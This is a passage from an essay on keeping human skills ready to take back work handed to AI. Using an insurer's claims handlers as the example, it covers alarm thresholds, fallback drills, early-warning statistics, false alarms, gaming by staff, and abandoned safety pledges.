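| 12 months a year | 12 months | 0 | none early enough |

An alarm value of zero means the insurer would have to respond on the day of the handover. In the bottom right-hand case even that would be too late, so the insurer would have to act faster or keep more people in practice from the start.

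The formula assumes that rebuilding time grows by the same amount each year. If it instead grows by a fifth each year, it rises from 16.7 months to 24 in two years, so the alarm has to come at 16.7 months. Rebuilding time can also jump. An insurer that dismisses its last experienced trainers might add a year to it at once, and no regular test would give advance warning. Managers should therefore be required to re-estimate rebuilding time before they approve such redundancies.

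Because estimates of rebuilding time tend to be too short, the alarm also needs a margin for error. If the insurer's estimate could be three months too low, it should subtract another three months and set the alarm at 15 months.

### Fallback drills

In a fallback drill, people run part of a function without AI while someone records their output, their errors and the time they take. The insurer could pick ten former handlers at random, notify them only that morning, and give them a random sample of the week's urgent claims. At their old pace of 20 claims a week each, they would decide 200. If they decided only 120, the insurer would need 67 handlers at that pace, instead of 40, to meet its minimum service of 800 claims a week.

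A drill large enough to measure speed may be much too small to measure accuracy. Suppose experienced handlers re-examine the 120 decisions and find that six, or 5%, are wrong. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even if every wrong decision led to a successful appeal, the insurer could not tell whether its handlers would stay within the limit of three successful appeals per hundred decisions. With 60 errors in 1,200 decisions, the range would narrow to between about 4% and 6%, which is clearly above the limit.

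The insurer can protect customers by running a *shadow drill*, in which handlers decide claims without seeing the AI system's answers but customers receive the system's decisions. This doesn't test whether handlers can reach the garages, issue the payments or calm an angry caller. A live drill tests all of this but is riskier, so the insurer might run shadow drills every few months and a small live drill each year. In both drills, someone has to make sure that handlers don't consult a chatbot on their phones.

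A drill measures what people can do now, but rebuilding time also depends on how quickly newcomers learn. The insurer could measure learning speed by training four recruits a year to the required standard without AI. If the first group needs 18 weeks and the third needs 24, rebuilding time is growing, even if the veterans' drill results hold steady.

Tests of how well people check an AI system's work are useful, but they don't measure whether people can take the function back. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* recommends letting reviewers practise on a library of cases with planted errors and tracking how often they intervene. Even checking may be tested too little. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) says of AI in education that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

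### What aviation learned about flying by hand

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. According to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, American regulators warned in 2013 that pilots were losing manual skills through their reliance on automation, and encouraged airlines to give them more practice at flying by hand. The regulators suggested practising when the workload was low.

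The guidance on flying by hand was advisory, and nobody reliably measured whether pilots followed it. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. An insurer would have the same problem if it told its claims handlers to stay in practice but didn't record how often they practised.

In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the plane, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. A drill made up of routine claims could similarly miss a loss of judgement,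 so the insurer should include awkward claims, such as one for a dent that may be older than the accident.

Drills should also include claims that the AI system has half finished, since a sudden failure would leave handlers with many of them. Knowledge at Wharton, an online business journal, describes an experiment in which game players received one of two kinds of help from AI. Recommended moves improved immediate decisions the most but left players less prepared for what followed. Prompts to slow down and think helped less at first, but those players played better later. Both groups did better than players without AI. If claims handling works the same way, a system that points out a suspicious photograph may preserve more skill than one that proposes a decision.

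### Statistical early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a different kind of warning, in how a system fluctuates. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), review the idea. A system near a tipping point may look much as it always has, but it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In a simple model,

*next deviation = a × present deviation + new shock*

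A deviation is the distance from the system's normal level. When *a* is close to 0, the system recovers almost at once, and when *a* is close to 1, it hardly recovers before the next shock. The number *a* is also the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between one reading and the next. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of the readings is σ²/(1 − a²), so the variance of the readings becomes about four times as large when *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

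Three possible warning signs are slower recovery, successive readings that are more alike, and wider swings between high and low readings. Suppose claims handlers working without AI are slower for a week after each change to the claims form. If they later need a month to return to their usual pace, their skill may be close to a level from which it won't recover without help.

Some evidence from nature is encouraging. Scheffer and his co-authors cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

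*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) objects that researchers often test these signals on historical systems they already know collapsed. In a well-known example of the prosecutor's fallacy, an expert at a California trial in the 1960s put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, although several people in a large city might match.

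To show how the error arises with warning signals, they simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so none was being pushed towards a tipping point. In 266 simulations the population collapsed anyway, by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation often rose more than they did in populations that survived. A population can only die out this way if several bad steps follow one another quickly, and such a run looks like slow recovery. Finding a signal before a past collapse is therefore weak evidence that it could have predicted the collapse.

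Studies of how organisations lose skills are open to the same bias. A historian who looked for warning signs in the records of Britain's submarine designers would probably find some. To know whether those signs predicted the loss of skills, the historian would also need the records of design teams that kept their skills through similar gaps. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, which avoid the bias because researchers examine every case, not only the collapses. They also fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 collapses and found no false alarms, though they warn that this method can be biased too.

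### What data the signals would need

Suppose the autocorrelation of an insurer's drill results rises from 0.6 to 0.8. By a standard approximation, the insurer would need about 100 readings at each level to be reasonably sure that the rise was not due to chance. Collecting them would take a century at two drills a year. Weekly tests would take just under four years, but each would add less information because skill changes so little in a week.

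The tests would also have to stay equally difficult, and the insurer would need a record of all disturbances, because changes in their size or frequency can mimic or hide the signals. Researchers would need the same data from many functions, including ones that stayed healthy, to learn how often the signals are wrong.

Even perfect data would not reveal every danger, because a sudden external change or a rare extreme event can push a system into a new state without any gradual approach, as Scheffer and colleagues explain. A mass redundancy could do this to a claims department. The signals can also appear before a milder change that people could easily undo. Nobody has yet shown that skills have the kind of tipping point found in Park and colleagues' model.

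The signals are most valuable when a system looks unchanged until it tips. An insurer can usually see its handlers leaving and their drill results falling, so for now it will learn more from those trends than from their autocorrelation. It can still use a suggestion from Scheffer and his co-authors, which is to disturb a system slightly on purpose and time its recovery. The insurer can do this by switching its AI off for a fortnight and timing how long handlers take to regain their old pace. If they needed three days last year and need eight this year, the insurer can treat the slowdown as a warning without relying on a theory of tipping points.

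### False alarms and missed alarms

Most alarms can be false even when a test is fairly good. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 automated functions, 20 of which are approaching their point of no return. Its test raises an alarm for 80% of those 20 and for 10% of the other 980. The regulator gets 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of the alarms are correct. The test also misses four of the 20 functions approaching their point of no return.

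Whether 14% is good enough depends on the response. It is worth responding when

*chance that the alarm is right × loss avoided > cost of the response*

If a refresher course costs £400,000 and would prevent a loss of £8 million, the insurer should run it whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. An alarm that is right 14% of the time justifies the course, but not spending £10 million to take the whole function back.

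The regulator could order a second test before taking any expensive steps. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 13 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, so more than half are correct. But the second test also wrongly clears about three functions that are in trouble, which raises the number missed to seven. The errors also may not be independent, since a flu outbreak could spoil both drills. It would be sensible to start a cheap measure, such as refresher training, after the first alarm and use the second test to decide on the expensive steps.

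### Gaming by the people measured

Scheffer and his colleagues note that traders who discover a predictable pattern in financial markets profit from it until it disappears. A measure of skill can similarly stop working once people have something to gain from the result. A claims director who wants to avoid an alarm could announce the drill a month ahead, send the ten best handlers and choose easy claims. Handlers could instead work slowly if they expect a bad result to bring back jobs.

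The insurer can make the drill harder to rig by having an outsider choose the date, the people and the claims. It should also publish the number of claims decided and the number of errors, because reporting only a pass encourages everyone to aim just above the threshold. Business Today advises using data on reviewers to help them improve, not to punish them, which would give handlers less reason to hide their mistakes. But managers would still have a reason to want a pass if a failed drill obliged the insurer to pay for 40 more handlers.

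### Thresholds that organisations abandon

An organisation can also measure honestly and then change the threshold. Anthropic is a recent example, although its threshold concerned the development of AI, not the handover of a function. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

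Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Critics saw the change as evidence that companies abandon voluntary commitments when they become burdensome. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear tripwires the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people would raise the alarm.

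The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A pledge that depended on what they did should have included that condition from the start. Ambiguous tests are at least as strong a reason to set the alarm earlier, as with the insurer's extra three months, as they are to remove it.

An insurer would face similar pressure. Keeping 40 handlers practised costs money that its rivals can spend on lower prices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper on catastrophic AI risk, describes how an organisation may recognise a danger and go ahead anyway because it expects its competitors to go ahead. It also notes that a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. A regulator could reduce the competitive pressure by applying the same threshold to every insurer.

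The insurer could also protect the threshold by setting aside money for the response in advance and requiring two years' notice before anyone can weaken the threshold. The insurer needs two years to notice and act, so a board that wanted to avoid responding to an alarm would have to change the rule before it knew the alarm was coming.

### Who has to prove what

Raising an alarm requires much less evidence than declaring a function permanently lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims a loss is irreversible has to explain why the realistic ways to recover will remain unavailable. If the insurer has not rebuilt its claims department after 24 months, an auditor can report that it missed the deadline, but not that it can never rebuild the department.

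For the insurer, the evidence might look like this:

| Route back | Evidence that the route is closed |
|---|---|
| Recall former handlers | Too few pass an unaided test or agree to return |
| Train new handlers | Nobody qualified can teach them, or timed training takes too long |
| Borrow handlers from other insurers | Other insurers have none to spare |
| Learn from records or an AI tutor | Recruits who learn this way fail a test on old claims |
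| Decide only urgent claims | Even these need more people than the insurer can find |
| Give customers more time | Advance payments cannot keep the harm tolerable |

Routes that fail on their own may work together, so testing each one separately isn't enough. If 15 former handlers return and other insurers lend 25, the insurer has the 40 it needs for 800 urgent claims a week. Some routes can also reopen, for example when a rival insurer closes and its handlers look for work.

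Companies that say they could easily go back to manual work should have to prove it too, and a recent live drill would be good evidence. Giving up too early may be the more dangerous error. An insurer that wrongly concludes it can never take claims handling back from AI has no reason to keep its last four handlers in practice, and once they leave, the conclusion may become true.
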